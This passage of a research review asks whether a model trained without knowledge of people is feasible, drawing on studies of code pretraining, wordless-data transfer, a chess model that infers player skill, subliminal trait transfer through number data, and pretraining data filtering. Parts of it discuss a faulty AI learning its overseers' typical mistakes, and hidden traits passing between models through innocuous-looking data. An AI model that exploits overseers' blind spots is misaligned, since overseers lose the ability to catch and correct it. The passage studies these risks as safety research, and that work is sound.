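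*Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal, 2024) tested this with descriptions of seven boxes. The model is told, for example, that Box 3 contains the paper and the string. It then reads up to 12 operations, such as removing the paper and the string from Box 3 and putting the coat in, and has to list each box's contents. Boxes that no operation touches are easy, since the model only has to copy the first description. LLaMA-7B, a general model, got 97.9% of the untouched boxes right but only 4.3% of the boxes that had changed, no better than picking at random from the objects mentioned with each box.

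Kim and colleagues compared general models with versions trained further on code. At 13 and 70 billion weights, Code Llama did consistently better than its parent, Llama 2, on boxes whose contents had changed. DeepSeek-Coder, which was trained on about four times as much extra code as Code Llama (2 trillion tokens), also beat the general model DeepSeek at 7 billion weights. The gains were small for the 7-billion-weight Code Llama and for CodeGemma, a code version of Google's Gemma. They suggest that both model size and the amount of code may matter.

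Predicting code seems to improve a model's ability to track changes, but even the best model made many mistakes. It was a 70-billion-weight Code Llama that had also been fine-tuned to follow instructions, and it got 64.9% of changed boxes right. Chen and colleagues had noticed a related weakness in the first Codex, which struggled with descriptions of long chains of operations and with matching operations to the right variables.

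Kim and colleagues didn't give any general model the same amount of extra text, so more text might have helped too. Models with extra training on mathematics gained little. At 34 billion weights, Llemma, a mathematical version of Code Llama, got 47.9% of changed boxes right, compared with Code Llama's 45.5%. These models are only a partial control, because Llemma had already learned from Code Llama's code and some of the other mathematical datasets were tiny by comparison.

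The boxes task involves no common sense, and nobody in it has any beliefs. But it is close to something that matters for STEM AI. Suppose Annie puts Jessica's cake in Box 1 while Jessica is watching, and moves it to Box 2 after she leaves. To say where the cake is, you only need to track the cake. To say where Jessica will look for it, you also need to track what she last saw. Code has a version of this as well:

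```python
cake = "Box 1"
jessica_thinks = cake
cake = "Box 2"
```

After these three lines, `jessica_thinks` is still "Box 1". Programs are full of copies that go out of date, and a model needs to handle them to predict what a program does. This practice might help a model reason about false beliefs, even when the copies have nothing to do with people, but that is speculation. Nothing in the code shows that people don't know what they haven't seen, and Kim and colleagues didn't test beliefs. The closest evidence is discouraging. Petty and colleagues cite a comparison of existing models by Coda-Forno and colleagues, who concluded that code pretraining did not improve results on behavioural tasks inspired by cognitive psychology.

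### Comments, names and issue threads

All these studies treat code as one ingredient, although it contains a good deal of English. Petty and colleagues acknowledge that they left the comments in and that programs also contain messages, such as the text a user sees on the screen. They leave testing code without comments to future work. They guess that a block of code next to an English description of what it does may be "meaningfully important" for the non-code tasks where code helps.

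Aryabumi and colleagues came closest to testing the contribution of the surrounding text. They trained one model only on code and others on data that replaced some of the code with other material, keeping the total at 200 billion tokens. The figures are changes relative to the code-only model.

| Replacement | Reasoning in ordinary language | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| 20% markup, such as Markdown and HTML | +2.8% | −15.7% |
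| 5% GitHub issues, 5% Stack Exchange, 5% notebooks | +6.3% | −9.4% |
| 10% synthetic Python problems | +9.0% | +44.9% |

The middle row is the most informative for restricted training, because a fairly small amount of discussion and explanation made the model noticeably better at reasoning in English. (Elsewhere, the team lists GitHub commits instead of issues among this material.) If this is the same code-only model that scored 18.3% below the text model, the replacement closed slightly more than a quarter of the gap. StarCoder's corpus had a larger share of issue threads and documentation, which may partly explain why StarCoderBase read English so well.

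In the bottom row, synthetic Python problems helped reasoning more than issues, forum threads and notebooks did, with a smaller share of the corpus. This complicates the conclusion that models learn everyday reasoning mostly from the text around code. The team generated these problems and formally verified them. A programming problem usually comes with an English statement, so the gain could be another effect of text, or clean and correct programs could teach better reasoning than the average file on GitHub. The team's dataset is private, so outsiders can't check how much English it contains.

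To separate the possibilities, a researcher could train the same model on four versions of one code corpus:

1. the original files
2. the files without comments and docstrings
3. the files with comments, but with every name scrambled
4. the files with neither comments nor meaningful names

If models 1 and 4 were equally good at tracking boxes, the ability would come from the programs themselves. If model 4 could still complete everyday plans, that would be much more surprising, because it would have learned that candles go on after baking from files that never mention candles. Removing comments shrinks the corpus, so the experiment would need Petty's two designs to separate the effect of losing words from the effect of having less data. Messages to users would need separate treatment, since changing them changes what the program does.

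None of the four studies compared the effect of code itself with that of the text around it. Madaan and colleagues and Kim and colleagues used models that were already trained, Petty and colleagues varied the share of code as a whole, and Aryabumi and colleagues varied what went alongside the code. Other researchers have trained a model on Java with the comments removed, but they were testing whether structure helps a model learn a human language, not whether it teaches common sense.

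## Can a model learn about language or people from data without words?

A model can learn skills from wordless data that later help it learn a human language, and some wordless data carries information about the people who produced it. But there is no good evidence that a model can learn what a birthday is from music, DNA or Java without comments.

### From piano music to Spanish

Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2020), in *Learning Music Helps You Read*, trained networks on piano music or Java code and then tested how well they coped with Spanish. They used LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads one token at a time and keeps a running memory of what came before. A language model of this kind stores what is particular to each word in its embeddings, which are lists of numbers, one list per word. The layers above the embeddings combine the words of a sentence. The experiment had four steps:

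1. Train a network on one kind of data, such as piano music, until it stops improving.
2. Freeze the layers that combine tokens.
3. Train the embeddings on Spanish Wikipedia, which gives the network a Spanish vocabulary.
4. Measure how well the network predicts Spanish text that it has not seen.

Because the layers that learned only from music are frozen, the network has to use them as they are to connect Spanish words. The researchers also replaced the words in each corpus with arbitrary numbers, using a separate numbering for each corpus. They had already removed the comments from the Java code, and the numbering hid the spelling of names as well. A name like `coordFactor` became, say, 4,512, so the Java model couldn't learn from the English words inside it.

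They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between at each step. Lower is better. These are averages over five runs:

| Training data in step 1 | Perplexity on Spanish |
|---|---|
| Random words, all equally common | 513.7 |
| Random words, as common as in Spanish | 493.2 |
| Piano music | 256.2 |
| Nested pairs of numbers | 171.0 |
| Pairs of numbers, not nested | 170.3 |
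| Java without comments | 139.1 |
| Turkish | 118.5 |
| English | 85.3 |
| Spanish | 52.3 |

The random words are the baseline. A network trained on them can still learn in step 3 which Spanish words are common, but its frozen layers have learned nothing about how words relate to each other. The network trained on Spanish shows the best result to expect. Training on music roughly halved the baseline perplexity, and training on Java cut it by more than two thirds, although both corpora were much smaller than the random one (23 million and 9.5 million tokens respectively, versus 100 million).

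Training reduces the logarithm of perplexity, so the logarithm is the fairer scale for comparing gains. On that scale, Java closed about 56% of the gap between random words and Spanish, and music closed about 29%. Turkish, which did worst of the 11 other human languages in the study, still did better than Java.

The pairs of numbers help to explain what the networks learned. To make the nested corpus, a program either writes a new number or repeats the latest number that has no partner yet, which gives sequences like 7 3 3 9 9 7. In the other corpus, each number also appears twice, but the pairs can overlap in any way. The program takes the distance between partners from the distances between related words in Spanish sentences. (That corpus therefore contains a little information about Spanish.)

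Linguists have often argued that nesting makes human language special, and Papadimitriou and Jurafsky were surprised that it made no difference here. They suggest that looking back for one related token may be just as useful as handling nested structure. Spanish often requires this, since a verb has to agree with a subject that may be several words earlier.

None of these networks had learned any Spanish before step 3. The Spanish vocabulary came from Wikipedia, and the networks transferred only a general ability to relate tokens to each other.

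### Why a second study found less

Chiang and Lee got a much worse result for Java in *Pre-Training a Language Model Without Human Language* (2020). They pretrained RoBERTa-style masked models with about 110 million weights on various kinds of data, then fine-tuned each whole model on eight English tasks from the GLUE benchmark, such as deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. The table shows the average score, where 1 would be perfect. For the right-hand column, they first fitted the embeddings to English Wikipedia, much like step 3 above.

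| Pretraining data | Average | Average with embeddings fitted first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Amino acid sequences | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Java without comments | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Random tokens, all equally common | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Random tokens, as common as in English | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Nested pairs | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Kannada, a language of southern India | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| English | 0.72 | 0.72 |

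Java did slightly worse than random tokens here but far better than them in the Spanish experiment. Both teams used the same Java corpus, so the difference must come from the setup.

The main reason is probably that the two teams measured different kinds of transfer. Papadimitriou and Jurafsky froze the layers that combine tokens, so training on Spanish could not improve them. Chiang and Lee retrained every weight on the English tasks, some of which had more than 350,000 training examples, so even a model with no pretraining could learn a lot during fine-tuning, and it scored 0.54. The Spanish experiment tests whether the pretrained layers are useful as they are, while the English one tests whether the model ends up better than one that started from random weights, which is harder to achieve. A model pretrained on Java could easily pass the Spanish test and fail the English one.

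Fitting the embeddings raised the Java score from 0.56 to 0.60, the largest gain in the table, but random tokens with English frequencies still scored slightly higher.

Chiang and Lee's Java model may also have memorised its corpus. Its loss, the error that training reduces, was 0.03 on the files it trained on and 1.03 on files held back. The corpus had only 10 million tokens, and the training schedule allowed up to about 380 passes through it. Once a model can reproduce its training files, further training does less to teach it general patterns.

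The poor protein result may have a different explanation. Amino acid sequences use only a couple of dozen letters, so nearly all of the model's 30,000 embeddings go untrained. Chiang and Lee tested this with nested data that used only 50 different tokens, and the average fell from 0.66 to 0.54. When they copied the 50 trained embeddings into the unused slots, it recovered to 0.62. The same change did not help the amino acid model, so they attribute its result to the protein data itself.

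The two studies agree about nested pairs, which were nearly as good as Kannada. But about 60% of the improvement over no pretraining came from a single task, rating how similar two sentences are, where the score rose from 0.17 to 0.76. That makes sense, since the model's pretraining consisted entirely of matching tokens. Nested pairs didn't improve scores on judging whether a sentence is positive or negative (0.82, compared with 0.83 for no pretraining and 0.88 for English) or whether it is grammatical English (0.11, compared with 0.13 and 0.34). Kannada didn't help on these two tasks either, presumably because they require knowing English words.

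Small differences in these averages mean little because Chiang and Lee used one random seed per task. On one paraphrase task, pretraining on random tokens scored higher than pretraining on English, 0.81 to 0.77.

### Does the head start last?

Both studies are from 2020. More recent ones have tried a stage of wordless data before ordinary pretraining, which some researchers call pre-pretraining.

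Nomura (2026), in *Listen and Chant Before You Read*, trained tiny models, the smallest with about 33,000 weights, on piano music and then on Wikipedia prose. After three passes through the prose, models trained on music first had a perplexity of 373, compared with 423 for models that started from random weights, an 11.8% improvement.

Music composed by a simple program, which repeats and transposes random motifs, gave an improvement of 12.2%. The difference between this and the improvement from real music is well within the noise. Real music needed only a third as much data to produce a similar improvement, but there is no sign that the models gained anything because people had composed it.

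The paper's headline figure is larger, at 17.5%, because it includes a stage of English poetry between the music and the prose. Since poetry contains words, that figure is not evidence about wordless data. Models with up to 400,000 weights kept a 5.5% lead when Nomura trained them until they had almost stopped improving, but these models had also trained on poetry. He did not try poetry without music, so the lasting lead could come from the poetry alone. In another control, a model that skipped the music but made two extra passes through the prose reached 367, slightly better than the 373 achieved with music.

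In larger models, the gains look smaller and are disputed. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, first trained models with 400 million to 3 billion weights on patterns from cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change state according to a rule. They report that this improved later language modelling by up to 6% and worked better than starting with about ten times as many tokens of ordinary text.

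*Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), by contrast, reports that models gradually lose what they learned from synthetic data once they start training on natural language. In its tests, repeating the same natural text was more useful than any of the synthetic corpora, even when there was little text to repeat.

For restricted training, the content of the head start matters more than its exact size. A model trained first on music or cellular automata still has to read billions of words to learn a language. If a developer removed every word from a corpus, the model would not learn those words through transfer from structure.

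### DNA and protein sequences

Among models trained on molecular data, only those trained without text are evidence of what a model can learn from data without words. Galactica could describe a protein in English because its corpus paired sequences with biologists' notes. *Can linguists better understand DNA?* (Wang, 2024) lists other models trained on both sequences and text, such as BioMedGPT and InstructProtein, as well as models trained only on sequences, such as ESM2 for proteins and HyenaDNA for DNA.

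Wang's own experiment mostly tests whether learning English helps a model with DNA, which is the reverse of this section's question. He took models already trained on ordinary language, such as GPT-2, and fine-tuned them to decide whether two English sentences mean the same thing. This is tricky because swapping two words can change the meaning. One pair differs in whether a man wants to return to England through Scotland or to Scotland through England. Wang then tested whether the models, without further training, could distinguish similar pairs of DNA sequences from dissimilar ones. GPT-2 got 78% right and a multilingual version of BERT got 89%, where guessing would get 50%.

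The models were no better than chance at deciding whether a DNA sequence codes for a given protein, which requires knowledge of biology. The DNA result is also unstable. Over repeated runs on one of the DNA sets, GPT-2's accuracy ranged from 52% to 79%, with an average of about 64%, and Wang reports the best run for many of his comparisons. The results show that a model that has learned to compare sentences can sometimes apply that skill to strings of DNA letters, but not that DNA can teach language.

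Wang trained one small model from scratch on about 10 GB of English, and another on the same English plus 10 GB of DNA and 10 GB of proteins. After the same fine-tuning on English sentence pairs, the English-only model scored 75% on French pairs and 67% on Chinese ones. The model also trained on DNA and proteins scored 72% and 67%, so the extra data didn't help it with either language.

Breslow, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners*, provide the best evidence that a DNA model can acquire a general skill. They studied Evo 2, a family of models with up to 40 billion weights that predict the next letter of a DNA sequence. (The paper's abstract describes the training as "predominantly" on such letters, and its main text as solely on them.)

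In-context learning is the skill of working out a rule from examples in the prompt, without any change to the weights. Breslow and colleagues wrote 100 rules that turn one eight-bit string into another, such as reversing the string or flipping every bit. They encoded the bits as DNA letters, gave the model up to 128 worked examples of a rule, and asked for the answer to a new string. With 128 examples, the versions with 7 and 40 billion weights answered more than 40% correctly. A baseline that always gave the most common answer in the prompt did much worse and didn't improve with more examples.

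Qwen3, a family of general language models, got about 35% at its best. Breslow and colleagues warn against concluding that DNA is better training data, because they deliberately used an unfamiliar format. Qwen3 copies strings easily when arrows and line breaks separate the examples, but it succeeded only one time in eight in their format. They call the result an existence proof. It suggests that a model can learn to pick up new rules by predicting any sufficiently rich sequence, not only human language.

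None of these studies tested for commonsense or social knowledge in a model trained on bare sequences, so the lack of positive results partly reflects a lack of attempts. Breslow and colleagues left out tasks that depend on meaning, such as matching countries to capitals, because a DNA model has had no exposure to the concepts. It is also hard to see how you would put a question about Jessica's party to a model that reads and writes only four letters. A positive result would be very surprising, since DNA contains no record of what people say, want or expect of each other.

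### Estimating a chess player's skill

Some wordless data records what people do. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained models with 25 million and 50 million weights on 16 million games from the chess site Lichess. The models learned to predict the next character from the moves alone, written as text such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". They were not given the rules, the players' identities or the players' skill levels.

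Predicting the next move well takes more than knowing the rules, though. A beginner and a master will often play different moves in the same position, so estimating the player's skill helps. Karvonen tested whether the model had learned to do this. He used a linear probe, a simple classifier that tries to predict something from the model's internal activity. If such a simple tool succeeds, the activity must already contain the information in an accessible form.

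The probe had to distinguish players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050. Most games in the data were between players rated 1550 and 1900. The probe was right 90.5% of the time for the larger model. The same kind of probe was right 69.3% of the time on an untrained network with random weights, so quite a lot of the signal is available without training the network. When Karvonen used a probe to predict the exact rating, the average error was 150 points for the trained model and 215 for the untrained one.

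He then checked whether the model uses this information when it plays. He averaged its internal activity over 2,000 games by strong players and over 2,000 games by weak ones, and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a "skill vector" that he could add to the model's activity or subtract from it during play. These are win rates for the larger model against a weak setting of Stockfish, a chess program:

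| Starting position | No change | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

In the bottom row, the model played badly after 20 random moves, and the probe classified 99.4% of such games as the work of weak players. Karvonen attributes the bad play to the model predicting what weak players would do next. When he added the skill vector, the model recovered much of its strength. So it could play better than it had been playing, and its estimate of the players' skill seems to have held it back.

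This is very narrow knowledge about people. The model has no word for skill, and nothing suggests that it could apply its estimate of skill to anything except chess moves. But Kumar and Garrabrant worried that a faulty system might work out which mistakes its overseers tend to make, and the chess result is uncomfortably close to that. A model that predicts how weak players continue a game has to learn something about the mistakes they make, and this one did so without reading anything about people.

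### A fondness for cats, in numbers

Data can also carry traces of the model that wrote it. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a language model can pass on a preference through lists of numbers, an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time.
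2. They ask it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers, such as 378, 232, 489.
3. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. They fine-tune a "student" model on the remaining answers, usually about 10,000 of them.
5. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

After training on numbers generated by a model that prefers cats, a student model names cats more often than before, even though that training data never mentions an animal. The usual control is a student trained on numbers from a model without the preference.

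The effect depends on several conditions, the most important being that the teacher and student largely need to start from the same pretrained model. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports a test in which a Qwen model with a preference for cats generated a million number sequences. After training on these sequences, a student built on the same Qwen model named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers. A student built on Meta's Llama did so in only a few percent, up from none in 1,000 answers before training. Some of that gap may be due to Llama itself rather than the mismatch, because Nief and colleagues found no subliminal learning with Llama 3.1.

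Nief and colleagues also argue that the effect is fragile. They found that it depends on LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. The effect was weak when the add-on was too small or too large, and it disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. The best size differed between animals, and a love of dolphins didn't transfer at any size.

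The student also needed the same system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation, in training and testing. With Qwen's default prompt in both, one student gave an answer containing "wolf" 50.4% of the time, compared with 8.9% before training. With an empty prompt in testing, the figure was 12.9%. These experiments used fairly small public models. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but it isn't clear whether the same limits apply there because OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works.

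The effect extends beyond numbers. According to *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), Cloud and colleagues also tested code and mathematical reasoning written by the teacher, and how strongly a trait was transmitted depended on the trait. This matters for restricted training because developers increasingly use existing models to write technical training data. A developer could check every line of such data for references to people, find none, and still pass on some of the leanings of the model that wrote it.

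But both the student and the teacher had already learned what a cat is from ordinary text, not from the numbers. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) uses preferences that every base model can already express, so that fine-tuning only amplifies them. The numbers seem to work by shifting weights that the two models share, which is why a student with a different starting point learns so little from them. A restricted model trained from scratch on numbers from a teacher that prefers cats has no concept of cats to amplify, and its random starting weights have nothing in common with the teacher's.

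The chess model, by contrast, started from random weights. It could learn about skill from the games alone because skill affects which moves people play. Whether a corpus reveals anything about people therefore depends less on whether it contains words than on whether people's choices shaped it. Evolution produced most protein sequences, so a model can learn little about human minds from them.

Mathematical proofs, the natural training data for a STEM AI, are closer to the chess games. Their writers varied widely in ability and chose which steps to leave out as obvious. Even if a developer translated every proof into bare symbols, a model that learned to predict them well would probably also learn to tell strong mathematicians from weak ones, and might learn what mathematicians tend to overlook.

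## Has leaving a subject out of the training data kept it out of a model?

Leaving a narrow subject out of the training data has mostly kept it out of the model. Researchers have removed documents or tokens on hazardous biology or medicine from the corpus before pretraining, a method called data filtering. The resulting models scored close to chance on some tests of the missing subject and lost little ability in other subjects. None of these experiments tried to remove knowledge of people, so they are only the nearest available evidence on restricted training.

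### One hazardous subject

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted to make models that are safer to publish, since anyone who downloads a model's weights can train it further and undo its safeguards. They tried to keep models from learning a certain kind of hazardous biology by filtering the training data. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, one on the full corpus and the others on filtered versions, and tested for the hazardous knowledge with exam questions on related but harmless facts.

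Their filter has two stages. The first flags any document in the corpus that contains at least two key terms from a list, which a language model extracted from 24,453 documents on the subject. In the second, a small classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled documents decides which flagged documents to drop. But in the main pretraining stage, the team skipped the classifier and dropped every flagged document, because they preferred losing harmless documents to missing harmful ones. This removed 8.42% of the documents.

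Measuring what the models still knew was harder than it sounds. The public test has four options per question, and the team found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46%. The unfiltered model got only about 50%. So they made two stricter versions:

- In one, they kept only the questions that three other models could not answer from the options alone.
- In the other, the model never sees the options side by side. It assigns a probability to each answer separately, and the most probable one counts as its choice.

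On the first version, the filtered models did worse than the unfiltered model but better than models whose knowledge the team had suppressed after training. On the second version, the filtered models scored at chance.

The team saw no loss of general ability on reading comprehension, 53 MMLU subjects outside biology, or two sets of questions about everyday objects and situations. A model can apparently keep its common sense when one in twelve documents is removed from its training data. This is encouraging for people who want to remove hazardous biology, but it also suggests that common sense may be hard to remove.

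The gap also persisted under further training. O'Brien and colleagues trained the models on up to 305 million tokens of text about the missing subject, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after pretraining. Even training on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid the suppression method, but it left the filtered models' scores unchanged. This suggests that the suppressed models still had the knowledge and the filtered ones had never acquired it.

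The team acknowledges that 300 million tokens is not much, since someone who can run 100 steps of training can probably run thousands. They expect data to be the main obstacle. The researchers who built the documents and tests on this subject reported spending over $200,000.

The filtered models could still use information about the missing subject when it was in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the abstract. They still knew English and general biology, so they could understand what the abstracts said.

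### How a classifier marks documents

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe a similar experiment at Anthropic on information about weapons of mass destruction. A classifier scores each document on how harmful it looks, and the team drops every document that scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold removes more of the weapons information, but also more of the ordinary chemistry and biology related to it.

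The team built six kinds of classifier and tested most of them on documents that a language model had written for the test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general model given written instructions on what to flag, did best. Its F1 score, which here measures how well the flagged documents match the harmful ones, was 0.96. A much smaller model fine-tuned for the task scored 0.94. Claude was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so the team used the small model, and also tried having Claude check what the small model had flagged.

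The version with the extra check failed completely, and the model trained on its output scored slightly higher on the hazardous questions than a model trained on unfiltered data. The team suspects that the artificial documents in the test differ too much from real ones. A classifier could therefore score very well in testing and still be useless as a filter.

Filtering with the small classifier alone lowered accuracy on the hazardous questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing gets 25%. This removed a third of the model's lead over guessing, with no significant drop in general knowledge, code or prose. The effect is much weaker than the one O'Brien and colleagues got. One reason may be that the unfiltered model knew little to begin with. After correcting for guessing, the unfiltered model knew about 12% of the answers and the filtered model about 8%. Some of that 8% could come from clues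 in the options, because Chen and colleagues did not report removing questions that can be guessed from them.

This result is for a single model size, labeled "medium", so it can't show whether filtering works better or worse as models grow.

### How a classifier marks tokens

Rathi and Radford (2026) tested this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, on models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. They removed medicine from the training data, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects, and tried to preserve biology. They filtered single tokens as well as whole documents. If an article about a hydroponic farm mentions food poisoning in one sentence, a document filter has to either drop the whole article or keep that sentence.

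Marking individual tokens takes more work, because nobody has a large collection of text with every medical word labelled. Their method has four steps:

1. Take an existing model and split its internal activity into thousands of features, using a tool called a sparse autoencoder. A language model describes each feature, for example as "references to health and medical information". About 600 features turned out to be medical.
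2. Mark a token as medical if it strongly activates at least two of these features, then extend the mark to neighbouring tokens that activate any of them. This way, the method marks the whole phrase "insert the catheter" instead of only the last word.
3. Train a small classifier on 8.2 million tokens, half of them medical. It uses the text on both sides of a token, since a virus may be a matter for doctors or for computer engineers.
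4. Run the classifier over the whole corpus and hide each marked token behind a placeholder. Alternatively, leave the token visible but don't train the model to predict it.

They measured the effect in compute, the amount of calculation used in training. The largest model trained with hidden tokens predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the compute. When they removed whole documents instead, the largest model did as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one thirtieth of the compute. Both effects grew with model size.

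The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams. Token filtering slightly reduced their performance in biology and had no noticeable effect on other subjects. On common health questions, the models trained with token filtering scored at least ten times lower for correctness than the unfiltered model. One of them wrote that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. Another had lost the medical knowledge but could still write in the tone of someone answering a worried patient. It began an answer with "Dry lips can indeed be a symptom of various conditions" and went on to list cancer and heart disease.

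The filter worked even though the classifier disagreed with the labels on about 11% of tokens. When Rathi and Radford deliberately added errors, even small increases made the filter noticeably less effective. A poor classifier can still be useful if it removes far more text than necessary, but this made the models worse at everything else too.

Filtering had a larger effect on bigger models, which is encouraging because you might expect them to learn more from the little that a filter misses. But Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, since a sufficiently capable model might learn the subject from a few documents that slip through or a few examples in a prompt. Their largest model was quite small, so we can't extrapolate from it with much confidence.

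Although the filtered models had learned almost no medicine, a simple probe of their internal activity could distinguish medical tokens from other tokens almost as well as it could in an unfiltered model, and the difference shrank as the models got larger. The probe did worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. Rathi and Radford think the models separate the kind of text they were trained on from the kind they weren't.

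It is hard to know how much AI companies filter their training data. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that the companies are "incredibly secretive" about their pretraining (*Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons*, 2025). OpenAI has said it filtered hazardous biology out of the training data for its open-weights model.

### A model that should know nothing after 1930

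Another way to leave subjects out is to train only on text from before a certain date. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe such a model in *Introducing talkie*. It has 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court cases. They also used a classifier to find documents in the corpus with anachronistic wording.

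The 1930 cut-off mostly held. In a test on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events, the model found events after 1930 harder to predict than earlier ones, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s. But some later information got in. An earlier version with 7 billion weights could identify Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and name several of his laws, though it gave the wrong years for two of them. The 13-billion-weight version could also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

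The team describes several ways for modern knowledge to get in:

- A catalogue gives the wrong date for a modern document.
- An old book has an introduction or footnotes that an editor added decades later.
- The software that turns scanned pages into text makes things up. Older programs produce garbled text, and the more accurate modern ones tend to insert modern facts.
- A modern model helps with the later training. The team used Claude models to judge talkie's answers and to hold practice conversations with it, and the smaller version came out of this answering in lists, like a modern web page.

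Help from a modern model could have this effect even if the corpus were perfectly clean.

Levine and colleagues also gave Python problems to models trained on pre-1931 text, with some finished functions in the prompt as examples. These models had no knowledge of digital computers. They did far worse than models trained on web text but solved a few problems. In one, the prompt included a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus to a minus. All their correct answers were single lines or small changes to the examples. The models improve slowly as they get bigger.

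A cut-off date does not show whether a model can do without knowledge of people. The corpus used to train talkie is full of such knowledge, and the team also fine-tuned the model on etiquette manuals and letter-writing guides.

### Working out what the documents leave out

Even a perfect filter might fail if the remaining documents contain enough hints. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can put such hints together in *Connecting the Dots*. They gave five large cities code names, so that Paris might be "City 50337". They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements per city, each giving the distance or direction between the coded city and a known one. All the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres away, and they added small errors to the distances so that the model could not just look up an exact match.

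No single statement identifies the city. The distance to Sydney, for example, only places City 50337 somewhere on a large circle. When the researchers asked which city it was, the model named the right one 56% of the time on average. It also did well on questions about the country and the local food. It did this without writing out any reasoning and with none of the statements in the prompt.

In another task, models trained on the results of individual coin flips, and the researchers checked whether they could tell a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time. Telling them apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. The models gave poor estimates, but those trained on the 80% coin consistently rated 80% as more likely, which was enough to classify 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models correctly.

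The ability was unreliable on harder tasks, such as recognising which two of five functions had produced a set of numbers. In 2024, Treutlein and colleagues thought it unlikely that the models of the time could do anything like this where it would matter for safety. This may not hold for newer models, since GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where they compared the two.

The experiment also differs from filtering because GPT-3.5 already knew about Paris, and fine-tuning only had to connect a code name to it. A model whose corpus never mentioned Paris could at best work out that there is a city at a certain spot. Building a concept from hints is much harder than recognising one, and none of the five tasks required the model to build one.

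Rathi and Radford, citing Treutlein and colleagues, warn that a model might learn something about medical words it can see, even if it is never trained to predict them. When they later trained their filtered models on medical text, the models that had seen the words needed only about a quarter as much of it to catch up as the models that hadn't. Leaving the words visible seems to have made the subject easier to learn later.

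### From hazardous biology to people

O'Brien and colleagues' filter relies on few documents outside the subject containing two of its technical terms. A similar list for knowledge about people would have to include words like "she", "wants" and "sorry", so it would flag most English text. Filtering single tokens doesn't solve the problem. If you hide every word about people in "The nurse phoned because Mrs Bell was lonely", only "The", "because" and "was" remain. Chess games contain no words about people to hide, yet Karvonen's model learned to estimate players' skill from the moves alone.

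In Rathi and Radford's experiment, removing medicine from the training data did little harm to the model's performance in other subjects, but the subject closest to medicine declined the most. Nearly every subject that people write about is close to people, so removing people from the training data would probably do more harm to the rest of what the model learns.

The effect also may not grow with model size when the aim is to filter out knowledge of people. It grew in experiments where a classifier could find most of the unwanted text, and a classifier for knowledge of people would miss a great deal.

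Resistance to further training would be much less useful for keeping knowledge about people out of a model. O'Brien and colleagues hope that an attacker will struggle to find good data on hazardous biology, but data about people is freely available, and a developer who wants the model to hold a conversation will have to supply some.

Code and scientific text also leak information about people. If an editor's footnote can teach a model about the United Nations, a comment in a code file can teach it that people dislike being woken up. Models trained on such text should also be able to learn about people from the prompt, to some extent. A model that has never learned what people are like would get less out of a paragraph about them than the filtered models got out of a biology abstract, but it could still learn about its overseers from their instructions.

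Filtering has also worked less well on general tendencies than on facts. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) filtered harmful content of all kinds. O'Brien and colleagues found that variants of the resulting models did not consistently resist further training better than unfiltered ones. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small set of documents, but fails for tendencies that don't need such knowledge, such as writing toxic text. Preferring stereotypes looks like one of these tendencies. Reasoning about what others believe is a skill rather than a tendency, but it doesn't come from a small set of documents either.

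Some narrow kinds of knowledge about people are easier to filter out. Facts about a named person tend to appear near the name, so a filter can search for names, and StarCoder's developers caught most full names this way. Writing about how people test and supervise AI systems is also fairly easy to recognise. Chen and colleagues suggest filtering out research papers that describe how an AI could deceive people or sabotage their work, and Rathi and Radford suggest the same for material on how researchers monitor and test models. Neither team has tried this. Such filtering might remove part of what Kumar and Garrabrant worried about, but a model trained on code reviews would still learn what reviewers object to.

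## Could a useful model be trained without knowledge of people?

A model that learned only from formal mathematics or simulations could probably stay ignorant of people, but it would be useful for only a narrow range of jobs. A model that learned from papers written in English or ordinary code would be more useful but would almost certainly learn something about people. Some researchers think a model with only a little of this knowledge would still be safer than an ordinary one. Others would let a model know about people and try to prevent it from having goals.

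### Could STEM AI compete?

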